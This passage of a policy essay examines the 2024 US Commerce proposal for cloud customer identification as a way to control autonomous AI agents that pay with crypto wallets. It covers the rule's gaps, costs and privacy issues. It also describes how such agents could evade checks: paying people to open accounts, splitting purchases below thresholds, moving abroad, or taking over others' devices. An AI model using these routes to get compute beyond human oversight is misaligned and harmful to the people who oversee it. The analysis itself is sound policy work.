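Marino and Juels want spending limits, wallets that need a human's signature, and contracts with an off switch. These would help with careless developers, but someone who wants to release an uncontrollable agent can leave them out. Such an agent still needs compute, and Marino and Juels note that control is sometimes possible where crypto is exchanged for goods and services.

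### The US proposal for cloud providers

On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The proposal covers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented processing power, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. It would require a written customer identification program (CIP), which National Law Review compares to the information banks keep on their customers.

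A rule proposed by the Department of Commerce would require cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024). They would also have to report foreigners who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Secretary of Commerce could exempt some providers and restrict customers from particular countries, as Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains.

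The department aimed the rule at foreign hackers, not at agents with wallets. Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said it would stop the hackers from using American cloud infrastructure to undermine national security, according to WTTL's *BIS Cloud KYC Rule Proposed*.

The proposal therefore leaves large gaps for agents. It doesn't require identity checks on American customers, or cover foreign cloud companies that don't resell American services. It probably doesn't cover single model calls either, because the buyer can't run their own software on the seller's machine.

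An agent with no principal can't be classed as an American or a foreign customer, because a wallet has no nationality. A provider would have to ask every customer for some information to find out whether the rule applied. A cautious provider would refuse an agent that could name neither a person nor a company.

Akin warned in *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* that the proposed rule would create a "substantial new compliance regime" for American providers. The trade group BSA asked for changes to the identification program, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements* (2024). The comment period closed on 29 April 2024 (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*).

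The proposal's status in December 2026 is uncertain, with no clear record of a final version, a formal withdrawal or a successor. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as proposed but not finalised, though its copy of the text dates from March 2025. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the one on AI in January 2025, but the one behind the identity checks dates from his first term. If the department finalised the rule, providers would have a year to comply, according to Mondaq.

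### Checking the buyer instead of the payer

Payment checks miss an agent that spends USDC from a self-custodial wallet. A check by the cloud company would apply however the agent paid. The company also controls the machine, so it can switch the agent off days after the payment has become final. But the agent may have other ways to get compute:

| How the agent gets compute | Would checking the buyer stop it? |
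|---|---|
| Rents a machine from a US cloud company | Yes, unless a person or company signs up for it |
| Rents through a reseller | Only if the reseller has to check its own customers |
| Buys single model calls | Only if the rule goes further than the 2024 proposal |
| Rents from a foreign company | Only if that country has a similar rule |
| Takes over other people's devices | No, because it doesn't buy anything |

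The check's value would also depend on who signs up. Qu and colleagues point out that agents can already hire people online for tasks in the physical world, and one of those tasks could be opening a cloud account. The provider would then have a real name, but it might belong to someone who was paid $50 and knows nothing about the agent. A name would still be more useful than a wallet address, especially if the law makes the account holder liable for what the machine does.

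The smaller the purchase, the larger the cost of an identity check relative to the price. Suppose each check costs the seller $2. That is 0.6% of the price of a week on a GPU ($336 at $2 an hour), 40% of the price of a $5 server, and 200 times the price of a one-cent model call. A large cloud company could spread the cost over years of business with the same customer. A small seller that takes wallet payments from strangers might have to give up one-off sales.

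If regulators exempted small purchases from identity checks, some agents could avoid the checks. An agent that buys its model calls elsewhere may need only a $5 server to keep its own software running. It could also split a larger job between many sellers and stay below the limit at each. Sellers could detect this only by sharing customer records, which would make the rule more expensive and more intrusive.

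Identity checks raise privacy concerns even without such sharing. Mondaq notes that providers would collect personal information about prospective customers as well as current ones, so a company could hold the passport details of people who never rented anything. A foreign journalist or dissident might have good reason not to give an American company their name. A credential that hides the customer's name, like those AP2 supports, would reduce this risk if the law let providers accept it.

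Identity checks are hardest to enforce on foreign sellers. Qu and colleagues argue that central control affects the "prevalence, not existence" of self-sovereign agents, because the agents can move between providers and countries. Reducing their number is still worthwhile, and an agent on a thin margin can't always afford to move. If the running costs in the blogging example rose by 20%, from $168 to $201.60 a week, the agent would lose money even without the cost of a server.

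A narrower rule would require identification only from customers, foreign or American, who rent large amounts of computing power. The cost of the checks would fall mostly on purchases large enough to absorb it, and the rule would make it harder for an agent with no person or company behind it to run a powerful model or thousands of copies. For smaller rentals, providers could watch for unusual automated purchases, as Qu and colleagues suggest, and switch off machines that cause harm. An agent on a single $5 server could still go unnoticed, as could the person who used to run it.
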